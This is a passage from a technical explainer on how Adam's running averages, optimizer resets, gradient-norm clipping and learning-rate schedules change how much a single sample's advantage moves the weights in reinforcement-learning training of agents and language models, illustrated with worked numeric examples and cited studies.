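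The numerator is the first moment and the denominator is the square root of the second, each divided by its value before the jump. Both equal 1 before the jump, so the weight moves one learning rate per step. When $k$ is very large, the first step after the jump is about $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ learning rates long, or 3.16 at the default settings, the same as after a long run of zero gradients.

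The next few steps are longer still. By the 12th step, $m$ has covered 72% of the distance to its new value, while $v$ has covered only 1.2%, and the step reaches its maximum of 6.57 learning rates. The 100th step is 3.2 learning rates, and the 1,000th is about 1.26. With a smaller jump, to ten times the earlier gradient, the first step is 1.81 learning rates and the longest, the 17th, is 5.20.

An advantage that arrives soon after a jump in gradient size moves the weight several times as far as it would once $v$, Adam's running average of squared gradients, has risen to match.

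Ellis and colleagues looked for such jumps by recording gradients while training PPO on Craftax-Classic, a game about gathering resources and surviving. With ordinary Adam, the length of the whole gradient rose by about 29% each time PPO started on a new batch of experience. For $k = 1.29$, the formula gives a maximum step of only 1.27 learning rates. The gradient also soon shrank to below its earlier average, and the steps shortened faster than the formula predicts. The recorded lengths are averages over many batches and cover the whole network, so individual weights may have had much larger jumps. Still, a step of 6.57 is an extreme case, and these measurements are no evidence that it is typical.

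### When one batch has an unusually large gradient

A single large gradient can have the opposite effect, making later advantages change the weights less. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 at every step for a long time, so Adam moves the weight by one learning rate (one unit) per step. The gradient then rises to 10 for one step, perhaps because a rare answer received a very large advantage, and returns to 1. Adam uses its default settings, $\varepsilon$ is negligible and there is no norm clipping.

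At the spike, the first moment rises to $0.9 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$ and the second to $0.999 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$. The weight moves

$$\frac{1.9}{\sqrt{1.099}} \approx 1.81 \text{ units},$$

where SGD would have moved it 10. After another $n$ steps the moments are

$$m = 1 + 0.9^{\,n+1}, \qquad v = 1 + 0.099 \times 0.999^{\,n}.$$

The leftover momentum adds about 7.7 units, nearly all within the next 40 steps. But the larger divisor shortens each ordinary step by 3.5% to 4.6%, a loss of about 12 units over 300 steps.

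The spike pushed in the same direction as the other gradients, yet after 300 steps the weight is about 3.5 units behind where it would have been without the spike. It is ahead for about the first 200 steps and behind after that. If the gradients stayed at 1 until $v$ had returned to normal, the weight would end up about 39 units behind. With SGD, the spike would have put the weight 9 units ahead permanently.

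Gradients in reinforcement learning are rarely this steady. If a weight's gradients are noise with a root-mean-square size of 1, the spike has the same effect on the divisor, so later pushes are initially about 5% weaker, whether their advantages are positive or negative. A spike of 100 would reduce the next pushes to 30% of their normal strength, and pushes a thousand steps later would still be at 46%.

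These figures depend heavily on $\beta_2$. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), the developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used 0.95, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues kept the default of 0.999 when they compared fine-tuning and RLVR. The table gives figures for both values, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and lengths in multiples of the learning rate.

| | $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | $\beta_2 = 0.95$ |
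|---|---|---|
| First step after a very large, lasting jump | 3.16 | 0.45 |
| Longest step after that jump | 6.57 | 1.10 |
| Step at a single spike of 10 | 1.81 | 0.78 |
| Strength of an ordinary push one step after the spike | 95% | 42% |
| Steps until the influence of a squared gradient halves | 693 | 14 |

With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the weight hardly overshoots after a jump. But a single spike weakens the next few pushes much more, and pushes take about 60 steps to return to within 10% of their normal strength. The spike's step is even shorter than an ordinary one, although its gradient is ten times larger.

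These numbers apply to a weight with a long history of gradients, but language-model runs are often short compared with the memory of the second moment. Most of the GRPO runs by Mukherjee and colleagues lasted about 270 steps. With one update per step and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first squared gradient still counts 76% as much as the latest one at the end of such a run, so the bias-corrected second moment is close to a plain average over the whole run.

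An early spike therefore has a much larger effect than the 5% above, because there are few other gradients to average it with. If ordinary gradients have size 1 and the tenth gradient has size 10, pushes on that weight have only 41% of their normal strength at step 20 and recover to 87% by step 270. An unusually large advantage early in a run can weaken the effect of every later advantage on the same weights until training ends, if nothing limits its gradient first.

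### Resetting the optimizer

Researchers have tried resetting part or all of Adam's state to keep old gradients from affecting new updates. Most of the evidence comes from agents that play Atari games, and much of it from deep Q-networks (DQNs), which learn to predict the total reward that follows each action. A DQN's gradient depends on the errors in these predictions rather than on advantages. The training code computes the targets for the predictions from a frozen copy of the network, and the targets change abruptly each time it refreshes that copy.

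Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, set both of Adam's moments and its step counter to zero at every refresh. They compared Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, with and without these resets on 12 Atari games, and varied the number of updates between refreshes. Resetting gave better scores at every interval they tried except the shortest, a refresh after every update. In that case Adam has no history, so every update is like its first step.

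As evidence that old gradients were harmful, Asadi and colleagues compared the first moment with the gradient just before and just after each refresh. The average cosine fell from 0.389 to −0.002. This drop may have occurred because the first moment included the newest gradient before the refresh but not after it. If all gradients were independent noise, the cosine would be $\sqrt{0.19} \approx 0.44$ with the newest gradient included and 0 without it, close to the measured values. The paper's formulas, however, include the newest gradient both times. If the measurements followed those formulas, a cosine near zero after the refresh would require the new gradients to be tiny or to cancel against the old average in almost the exact proportion needed, in game after game.

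Their other experiments suggest that the second moment was the larger problem. Resetting only $v$ helped considerably, resetting only $m$ did not, and resetting both worked best. This fits the fact that old gradients fade from $m$ within a few dozen steps but stay in $v$ for thousands. Resets at random times also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to the change of targets.

Ellis and colleagues proposed keeping both moments and resetting only the step counter $t$, which Adam uses for the bias correction. The correction then treats the old averages as if they had just started from zero. On the $n$th step after the reset, it multiplies the length of the step by

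$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}{1-\beta_1^n}.$$

If Adam's step count is reset but its moment averages are kept, the bias correction multiplies the step size by 0.32 on the first step after the reset and by 0.15 on the twelfth. After a very large jump in gradient size, this factor exactly cancels the overshoot, and the weight moves one learning rate per step. If there is no jump, the steps are much shorter for a while.

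They tested the methods with DQN on Atari-10, ten games used to estimate the median score on the full Atari collection. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, resetting only the counter scored 65.7%, ordinary Adam 28.8%, and a full reset 23.5%. The full reset did worse than no reset, which contradicts the earlier result.

Ellis and colleagues also ran the 12 games from the earlier study. Their scores with full resets were broadly similar to those of Asadi and colleagues, but their scores with ordinary Adam were considerably higher. The two studies therefore differ mostly in how well Adam performs without resets. The earlier study trained for three times as many frames in this comparison and used different game settings, and either could have affected the baseline. On these games, resetting only the counter gave a higher interquartile mean score than ordinary Adam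 but a lower median.

The PPO experiments are more relevant here because PPO uses advantages. Ellis and colleagues applied each reset whenever PPO collected a new batch of experience. Full resets did much worse than ordinary Adam. PPO makes only 16 updates per batch with the Atari settings, so Adam had to rebuild both averages from a few gradients after each full reset. Resetting only the counter beat ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for ordinary Adam.

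Better handling of jumps probably doesn't explain this improvement, since the measured jumps were small. Without a jump, the counter reset multiplies the length of the 16 steps by 0.18 on average, but the learning rate in these Atari runs was 0.002, eight times the 0.00025 used for ordinary Adam. The average step was therefore about as long as with ordinary Adam, but more of the movement came at the start of each batch. Ellis and colleagues point out that without large jumps their method amounts to lowering the learning rate within each batch. The Atari runs also differed in the threshold for norm clipping and in a setting for estimating advantages.

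A third remedy is to use the same decay rate for both averages, $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed this in 2023 after finding that agents' performance could collapse in long runs. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so $|m|$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{v}$, and Adam's step for each weight cannot exceed the learning rate. In PPO experiments by Ellis and colleagues, however, equal decay rates did not improve on the defaults on Atari and made no significant difference on Craftax. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) cites better results with both rates at 0.95 or 0.975, but as guidance for pretraining language models, where the data do not depend on the policy.

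Liu and colleagues used full resets of Adam's state while training a 1.5-billion-weight language model with reinforcement learning. They trained it on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions, with a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. When they extended their first run, the model's score on programming problems from the website Codeforces dropped sharply. They then replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model, cleared Adam's state and continued with otherwise unchanged settings. Validation scores started rising again, and they repeated the procedure several times.

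This shows that a language model can keep improving after Adam's state is cleared, but not that clearing it caused the improvement. The procedure also replaces the reference copy, which removes most of the penalty, and Liu and colleagues introduced the procedure because they had seen the penalty increasingly dominate the loss and slow learning. Separating the two effects would take three runs from the same checkpoint: one that replaces only the reference copy, one that clears only the optimizer state, and one that does both.

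## What does gradient-norm clipping do to a single sample's advantage?

Norm clipping shortens an unusually long gradient before it enters Adam's running averages. When clipping occurs, every sample in the batch has less effect on the weights, regardless of its advantage.

### The clipping factor

The norm of a gradient is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries, with one entry for each weight. With $\tau$ for the threshold, the clipping factor $c$ is

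$$c = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\right),$$

and the training code multiplies the whole gradient $g$ by it. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, give the same formula in other letters.

Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and a sample has an advantage of 2. If the batch gradient has norm 0.5, clipping leaves it unchanged. If the norm is 4, clipping multiplies the whole gradient, including this sample's contribution, by one quarter. With SGD, the sample then changes the weights only as much as it would have with an advantage of 0.5 in the first batch.

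The sample's own advantage also affects the factor. Suppose the rest of the batch has a gradient of length 3, and the sample adds a gradient at right angles to it whose length equals the advantage. With a threshold of 1, clipping gives:

| Advantage | Norm before clipping | Sample's part after clipping | Rest of the batch after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
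| 40 | 40.1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Raising the advantage from 1 to 4 makes the sample's contribution to the clipped gradient 2.5 times as large. Raising it from 4 to 40 increases that contribution by only another 25%, but removes almost all the influence of the other samples.

Norm clipping shrinks every sample's gradient by the same factor, so the direction of the batch's gradient doesn't change. PPO's ratio clipping instead zeroes the gradient from individual tokens. On the first update after collecting new experience, every ratio is 1, so ratio clipping does nothing, but norm clipping may still shrink the gradient.

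Ratio clipping doesn't limit the length of the gradient either. If a token with a negative advantage has become 20 times as likely since the policy produced it, PPO keeps the token's gradient and multiplies the advantage by 20.

### All samples in a batch share one factor

Clipping scales every sample's contribution to a batch's gradient by the same factor, so a sample that contributed twice as much as another still does after clipping. However, clipping changes the relative size of the updates from different batches. Without clipping, SGD would move the weights eight times as far on a batch with gradient norm 4 as on one with norm 0.5. With a threshold of 1, it moves them only twice as far.

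The norm of the averaged gradient depends on both the size of the samples' gradients and how well their directions agree. Suppose 64 samples each have a gradient of length 8. If the directions are independent, the gradients mostly cancel and their average has a length of about 1, so clipping at a threshold of 1 changes it little. If all 64 point the same way, the average has length 8 and clipping removes seven eighths of it. A long gradient can therefore come from a few extreme samples or from a clear signal that many samples share, and clipping shrinks it by the same factor in either case.

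Batch size affects clipping for the same reason. If the engineer splits the 64 independent samples into four minibatches of 16, each minibatch has a gradient norm of about 2, and clipping halves the effect of every sample.

In PPO, the clipping factor can also depend on the value network, which supplies the baseline. The PPO loop that Ellis and colleagues describe adds the policy loss and the value loss and takes one gradient of the sum. If the policy gradient has norm 0.5, the value gradient has norm 2, and the two involve different weights, the combined norm is 2.06. A threshold of 0.5 would leave the policy gradient unchanged if it were clipped separately, but clipping the combined gradient multiplies it by 0.24. In this example, poor predictions by the value network cut the effect of every advantage by about three quarters. GRPO has no value network, but a penalty for drifting from the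 starting model still adds to the norm.

### Clipping samples one at a time

Some methods clip each sample's gradient before averaging. Koloskova and colleagues describe the best-known one, differentially private SGD, which clips the gradients this way and then adds random noise, so that the model can reveal only a limited amount about any single training example. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) presents such clipping as a way to make training more robust and faster.

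Per-sample clipping changes the relative weights inside a batch. In the earlier GRPO example with one correct answer out of eight, the correct answer's advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38, so the advantages sum to zero. Suppose each answer's gradient norm equals the absolute value of its advantage. A per-sample threshold of 1 cuts the correct answer's gradient norm to 1 and leaves the wrong answers' gradients unchanged. The wrong answers' norms still sum to 2.65, so the update now puts more weight on discouraging them than on encouraging the correct answer.

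Differentially private training has a similar problem. Koloskova and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bagdasaryan and others in which underrepresented classes had larger gradients, so clipping affected them more.

Micro-batches raise the same issue in a milder form. Training code often splits a minibatch into these smaller pieces to save memory. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026), for example, splits minibatches of 256 into micro-batches of 64 for the policy. The split makes no difference if the code adds up the micro-batch gradients before clipping. If it clips each one first, a sample loses weight because it shares a micro-batch with samples that have large gradients.

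### Clipping followed by Adam

If no batch's gradient norm exceeds the threshold, Adam works as the earlier sections describe. This may be common in RLVR. In the GRPO run for which Mukherjee and colleagues gave effective learning rates, a typical weight's root second moment was at most about $4.5\times10^{-6}$ after bias correction. A billion weights with gradients of that size have a combined norm of about 0.14, so a threshold of 1 would not clip them unless a small share of weights had much larger gradients.

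If every batch's gradient norm exceeds the threshold, clipping rescales all the gradients to the same norm. A batch of norm 40 then adds no more to Adam's first moment than a batch of norm 4, instead of ten times as much. If the original norms were already equal, clipping only multiplies the gradients by a constant, which Adam cancels. For the same reason, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.1 has almost no effect as long as all the gradients stay far above Adam's $\varepsilon$. A norm of 1 spread evenly over a billion weights still gives each weight a gradient of about $3\times10^{-5}$, far above the default $\varepsilon$.

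When every gradient in a run is clipped, the overall scale of the rewards also stops affecting the updates, even with SGD. Multiplying the policy gradient by ten halfway through such a run leaves the clipped gradients unchanged, so Adam's averages don't have to adjust.

If only some batches exceed the threshold, clipping reduces their weight relative to the others. But it also keeps large gradients from inflating Adam's second moment as much. In the previous section's example, a single gradient ten times the usual size weakened later pushes by about 5%. Clipping at twice the usual norm reduces that to 0.15%. The difference is larger early in a run: after a spike at step 10, pushes at step 20 have 93% of their normal strength with clipping and 41% without it. For a very large, lasting jump in gradient size, clipping reduces the longest step from 6.57 times the learning rate to 1.88 times.

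These figures assume that the gradient grows by the same factor across the whole network. Norm clipping gives almost no protection against a spike in a small part of the network. Suppose a billion weights have gradients of similar size, and the gradients of the 4,096 weights in one word's embedding become ten times larger. The norm of the whole gradient rises by only about 0.02%, so the spike enters Adam's averages in full. Conversely, if a spike elsewhere in the network makes the norm ten times larger, clipping cuts the push on a weight with an ordinary gradient to a fifth.

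Clipping after Adam's division instead of before it avoids part of this problem. The FAdam optimizer (Hwang, 2024) divides each gradient by the square root of its second moment, limits the root-mean-square size of the result to 1, and then applies momentum. The second moment still includes the raw gradient, so a spike increases the divisor for later steps, but the limit is relative to each weight's usual gradients. In supervised experiments with text, speech and images, Hwang saw no benefit from adding ordinary norm clipping.

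### Clipping shifts the average gradient

Clipping preserves the direction of each gradient, so it only slows training when there is no noise. When gradients are noisy, it can change the direction in which the weights move on average. For example, a model with a single weight might have a gradient of −1 in nine batches out of ten and, because of a rare success, +12 in the tenth. The average is +0.3, so SGD raises the weight over time. Clipping at a threshold of 2 reduces the +12 to +2 and the average to −0.7, so SGD lowers the weight instead. Adam's average step also changes sign, from about +0.08 times the learning rate without clipping to −0.61 times with it.

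Koloskova and colleagues use a similar case in their proof. The minimum of the loss is at $-4\sigma$ about 7% of the time and at 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. The average loss is lowest at $-0.27\sigma$. With a threshold of $\sigma$, clipped SGD settles at about $-0.07\sigma$ because clipping caps the size of the rare outcome's gradient at $\sigma$.

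In general, they show that clipped SGD can be sure to reduce the true gradient only to a size of about

$$\min\left(\sigma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}\right).$$

They also construct problems in which clipped SGD does no better than this, apart from a constant factor. Neither a smaller learning rate nor longer training removes the error. In their tests on a quadratic function with lopsided noise and on a small classification task, smaller steps brought ordinary SGD closer to the optimum but did not help clipped SGD.

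The bias from clipping disappears if the noise is symmetric, because clipping then removes as much on one side as on the other, or if the noise is bounded and the threshold is high enough. Larger batches reduce the bias in ordinary norm clipping because averaging makes the batch gradient less noisy. They don't reduce it in per-sample clipping, which clips each gradient before averaging, so the bias term that Koloskova and colleagues derive for private SGD does not contain the batch size.

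Later work confirms and refines this. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) proves that SGD with a fixed clipping threshold settles away from the minimum in a simple quadratic problem with asymmetric noise. *High-probability convergence of adaptive, proximal, and clipped Adam-type methods* (2026) covers optimizers related to Adam and finds that the bias shrinks in proportion to $\tau^{1-q}$, where $\tau$ is the threshold and the noise has a finite $q$-th moment for some $q$ above 2. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the bias faster when extreme gradients are rarer. If $q = 4$, doubling the threshold reduces the bias to an eighth of its size.

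Raising the threshold reduces bias but lets more noise through, which increases variance, as *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) describes. Lower variance does not always speed up learning. In the simulations of *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025), clipping reduced the variance at every noise level, but plain SGD did much better under the most extreme noise. The paper suggests that the untuned thresholds made the early clipped steps too small.

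### Which samples produce large gradients?

In reinforcement learning, the effect of this bias depends on what the batches with large gradients contain. If they contain rare successes, clipping slows learning from those successes. But the available evidence suggests that large gradients come more from penalties. In PPO training of language models, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) found that actions with negative advantages had disproportionately large gradients and dominated the updates.

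The formula given earlier for a token's push on its own score, $(1-\pi)\cdot\rho\cdot A$, helps explain why. For a token with an old probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −1, the gradient starts with a magnitude of 0.10. The magnitude grows as training makes the token less likely, reaching 0.22 at a probability of 0.72. Below that probability, ratio clipping sets the gradient to zero.

The paper attributes gradient spikes to unlikely actions in one place and to actions with a probability near 0.5 in another. Both fit the formula. Since $\rho$ is the current probability divided by the old one, the gradient is largest when the old probability was small and the current one is near 0.5. A token whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.5 has a gradient of 25 per unit of advantage. Ratio clipping prevents such a large gradient if the advantage is positive, but not if it is negative.

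If penalties usually cause the large gradients, norm clipping mostly reduces the weight of batches in which penalties dominate. It doesn't favour the rewarded answers within such a batch, because it scales every answer's contribution to the gradient by the same factor. Comparing the advantages in clipped and unclipped batches from the same run would directly test whether penalties are usually the cause.

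Large gradients can also indicate unreliable advantages. Li and colleagues examined a failed PPO run that trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Between about steps 250 and 300, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The norm of the policy gradient then exploded. A modified version of PPO computed one probability ratio per turn of the interaction instead of per token. Its gradient norm was several orders of magnitude smaller but still spiked to between 1,000 and 2,000. Clipping such a gradient to a norm of 1 would leave each sample in the batch with at most a thousandth of its normal effect under SGD.

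### Does norm clipping prevent training from collapsing?

Li and colleagues tested this by running PPO with and without norm clipping on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Without clipping, performance collapsed shortly after its peak. Clipping delayed the decline but did not prevent it. They saw a similar late decline when they trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics with clipping, using three random seeds.

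Their explanation is that norm clipping treats reliable samples the same as those that no longer fit the current policy. A misleading gradient still points in the wrong direction after clipping. Adam may add to the problem. If nearly every batch exceeds the threshold late in a run, Adam's divisor adapts to the clipped gradients, and consistent gradients again produce steps of about one learning rate. Clipping would then limit the damage from isolated bad batches but not from a long series of them. This effect of Adam would fit a delayed decline, but the experiment does not test for it.

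Li and colleagues' own method also multiplies each minibatch's gradient by a single factor, but bases that factor on the part of the gradient that ratio clipping has removed. If that part's length exceeds 1, the method divides the remaining gradient by that length. Together with per-turn ratios, this kept training stable on Natural Questions with and without norm clipping. Per-turn ratios alone still left occasional sharp drops in performance, so the rescaling probably contributed to the stability. This suggests that it matters which batches are scaled down, and that a long gradient is an imperfect sign of a bad batch.

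Norm clipping seems to help slightly on simpler tasks. According to Ellis and colleagues, many reinforcement-learning programs clip the norm before applying Adam, and a large 2020 study by Andrychowicz and others found that a threshold of 0.5 improved performance slightly. That threshold does not carry over directly to language models, which have many more weights. If the gradient is spread evenly, a norm of 0.5 allows each weight a gradient of $5\times10^{-4}$ in a network with a million weights, but only $1.6\times10^{-5}$ in one with a billion. The same threshold could clip every batch in one run and none in another, so readers need a record of the gradient norms to judge how clipping changed the effect of advantages on the weights.

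## Does the same advantage count for less late in training?

The same advantage counts for less late in training if the learning rate has fallen. The learning rate multiplies the update that norm clipping and Adam produce, so it scales each sample's contribution too. At a tenth of the peak rate, an advantage changes the weights a tenth as much as it would at the peak, other things being equal. The learning rate at that step doesn't by itself determine how much of the change survives in the final policy.

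### Common schedules

Many runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a large rate can do damage before the gradient statistics have settled. Adam's first step, for example, moves nearly every weight by a full learning rate. With 100 steps of warmup, the first step uses only a hundredth of the peak rate, so the advantages in the first batches change the weights very little.

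After warmup, a constant schedule keeps the rate at its peak, and linear decay lowers it in a straight line. Cosine decay, in the form that *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives, follows

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t-T_w)}{T-T_w}\right),$$

where $T_w$ is the number of warmup steps and $T$ the length of the run. The rate stays near its peak at first, falls fastest halfway through and levels off at the end. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the peak for most of the run and lowers the rate only near the end. A triggered schedule has no fixed timetable and lowers the rate in response to an event in the run, such as a sudden increase in the length of the answers.

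For a run of 1,000 steps without warmup, these are the rates as fractions of the peak:

| Schedule | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 900 | Step 100 relative to step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Linear to zero | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Cosine to zero | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 40 |
| Cosine to a tenth of the peak | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 8 |
| Constant to step 800, then linear to zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

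If the learning rate decays linearly to zero over 1,000 steps, a sample at step 100 gets nine times the learning rate of one at step 900, even if both have the same advantage, log-probability gradient, clipping factor and Adam divisor. Adam cancels a constant factor in the advantages, but it can't cancel this one because it multiplies by the learning rate after the division.

Momentum changes the ratio slightly, to about 9.8, because it delays each push by nine steps on average, and the learning rate is a little lower by then. Momentum also reduces the effect of the last few batches under any schedule. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, training stops after applying only a tenth of the final batch's push.

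### What survives to the end of training

Later updates can overwrite a sample's effect, so the sample at step 100 does not necessarily have nine times as much influence on the final policy as the one at step 900. Suppose reward is highest at one value of a weight, and SGD at the peak learning rate closes 1% of the remaining gap to that value at each step. Any change made by a single sample then also shrinks by 1% per step at the peak rate, and by proportionally less as the rate falls. Under linear decay, the sample at step 100 moves the weight by 0.9 units, of which 1.7% remains at step 1,000. The sample at step 900 moves it by 0.1 units, of which 95% remains. The later sample therefore has about six times the effect of the earlier one on the final weight.

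If SGD closes only 0.1% of the gap per step, 67% of the early push remains and the early sample has six times the effect of the late one. Under the same schedule, either sample can have the larger effect, depending on how strongly later training pulls the weight back.

Early updates also change which actions the policy samples later. Say a model tries a certain method on 1% of its attempts at a problem, and an early success raises this to 2%. The chance that a group of eight answers contains the method at least once goes from 7.7% to 14.9%. Each further success can receive its own advantage, so part of the early sample's effect is indirect, through later updates. The size of the early sample's own update therefore doesn't show how the final policy would differ without that sample.

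The same reward may also earn a smaller advantage later in training, as more of a group's answers become correct. In the earlier GRPO example, the lone correct answer has seven times the advantage it would have as one of seven correct answers. If the first case occurs at step 100 and the second at step 900, linear decay increases the difference in their effect on the weights to 63-fold, ignoring any change in Adam's divisor.

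### Which schedules people use

Classic PPO code lowers the learning rate linearly to zero, starting from $2.5\times10^{-4}$ on Atari games and $3\times10^{-4}$ on simulated robots, according to ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022). The article cites two studies in which the decay helped. In one, by Andrychowicz and colleagues, it improved results on four of five tasks, though the gains were fairly small.

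For deep learning in general, Google's *Learning rate* guide recommends a non-constant schedule, with linear or cosine decay as the default. For reinforcement learning on language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead recommends a constant rate after a short warmup, partly because linear and cosine decay need a run length set in advance, and nobody knows then how long such a run should last. It also argues that the usual rate of $10^{-6}$ is already so low that further decay would make the updates too small to notice.

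Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 include both constant and decaying learning rates, so a constant rate is not the standard. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, used a constant rate with no warmup. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) used GRPO with a peak rate of $10^{-6}$, warmup over the first 10% of steps and cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check mathematical proofs, used a cosine schedule with a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a 5% warmup. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) also used a cosine schedule and tuned the rate for each model, trying values from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$.

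The choice of schedule can decide whether a run works. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on hard mathematics with GRPO, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64. With a constant rate, the policy collapsed under every training method they tried. Warmup over 10% of the steps, followed by cosine decay to 15% of the peak, prevented the collapse. They introduced warmup and decay together, and the combination also lowers the average rate to about 57% of the peak, so it is hard to tell which change helped. A run at a constant rate of $5.7\times10^{-6}$ would test whether the lower average is enough by itself.

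Their schedule did not prevent every collapse. Some of their runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. The size of the correction depends on a number called the rank. Under the same schedule, accuracy was 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128.

LoRA also complicates the idea of a constant schedule. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

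$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so at first a change in $A$ has no effect on the model. As $B$ grows, the same change in $A$ alters $W'$ more and more. Thinking Machines describes this as an implicit schedule in which the effective learning rate rises during training. With LoRA and a constant nominal rate, then, the same advantage could count for more late in training than at the start.

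### Lowering the rate when answers get longer

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposed a learning-rate schedule tied to the length of a model's answers. The researchers trained the Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion weights on about 13,000 mathematics problems. They made one update per batch of 64 problems, with 16 answers to each problem. They calculated each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem.

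At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 4-billion-weight model's validation accuracy collapsed near step 300. The training-inference mismatch grew at about the same time. This mismatch arises because one program generates the answers in such runs and another computes the gradients. The two programs do their arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer even when they use the same weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on the weights that training has reached, as well as on numerical precision, which is how many engineers explain it.

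The gradient norm rose as well. Zhang and colleagues read this as growing noise, on the grounds that the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training problems. That is a plausible inference, though not a direct measurement of noise. It led them to a standard argument for smaller steps. For SGD with unbiased noise, the expected improvement in one step is at least

$$\eta\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla J\|^2 - \frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,\text{Var}.$$

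Here $J$ is the expected reward, $L$ limits how fast its gradient can change as the weights move, and Var is the variance of the noise. Lowering the learning rate $\eta$ tenfold cuts the first term about tenfold but the noise penalty a hundredfold. With $\|\nabla J\|^2 = 1$, $L = 1$ and a variance of 100, the bound is −0.405 at a rate of 0.1 and about +0.005 at a rate of 0.01. The same batch of advantages is therefore guaranteed to raise the expected reward on average at the lower rate but may reduce it at the higher one. The argument applies only loosely to Adam, which already takes shorter steps when gradients are noisy.

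They then trained at a constant learning rate of $10^{-7}$. Accuracy grew unevenly and surged at about step 1,500, and the mismatch stayed much smaller. If the rate only scaled the effect of every advantage, this run would have repeated the first one more slowly, with steady growth and a collapse around step 3,000. One possible reason for the difference is that at the lower rate the weights need about ten times as many samples to move the same distance, so more of the noise cancels. The run also contradicts the claim that updates below $10^{-6}$ become invisible.

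Training at a rate of $10^{-7}$ is slow early on, so Zhang and colleagues wanted a high rate at first and a low one before the collapse. They could not time the switch by counting passes through the data. When the model trained on a quarter of the problems, it collapsed later than when it trained on all of them. With 2.5% of the problems, it was still improving after 300 steps, or about 60 passes.

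Answer length was a better warning sign. In both models, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, long before the collapse. The paper also proves that the mismatch can distort the gradient by at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. Tripling the length raises this limit ninefold, although the actual distortion may grow far less.

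Their rule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a floor of 10% of the initial rate. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the length surges, based on these runs:

| Model | Surge at step | Halving interval | Interval relative to surge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 110 | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 4 billion | 110 | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better |
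| 4 billion | 110 | 250 | 2.3 | Collapsed later |
| 8 billion | 90 | 100 | 1.1 | Little loss from early decay |
| 8 billion | 90 | 160 | 1.8 | Best |
| 8 billion | 90 | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

With an interval of 204, the learning rate reaches its floor at step 816, so a sample at step 100 is trained on at ten times the rate of an identical sample at step 900. This schedule gave higher peak accuracy than the constant rate on both models, and it kept the mismatch and the gradient norm low.

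Zhang and colleagues also tested whether other remedies made the rule unnecessary. Training still collapsed when they switched from bfloat16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer gaps between numbers, but the rule prevented the collapse in FP16 too. They then tried importance sampling, which reweights each token by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Capping that ratio at 2 prevented the collapse without any decay, though adding the rule still raised accuracy. Dropping tokens with a ratio above 2 prevented the collapse only when combined with the rule.

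The evidence covers one family of models and one dataset, and the paper presents its results as training curves. The factor of 1.8 is a rough guide at best, because it comes from two models whose surges were only 20 steps apart. The rule is also less automatic than the word "triggered" suggests, because someone has to spot the surge and set the interval, which the algorithm takes as an input.

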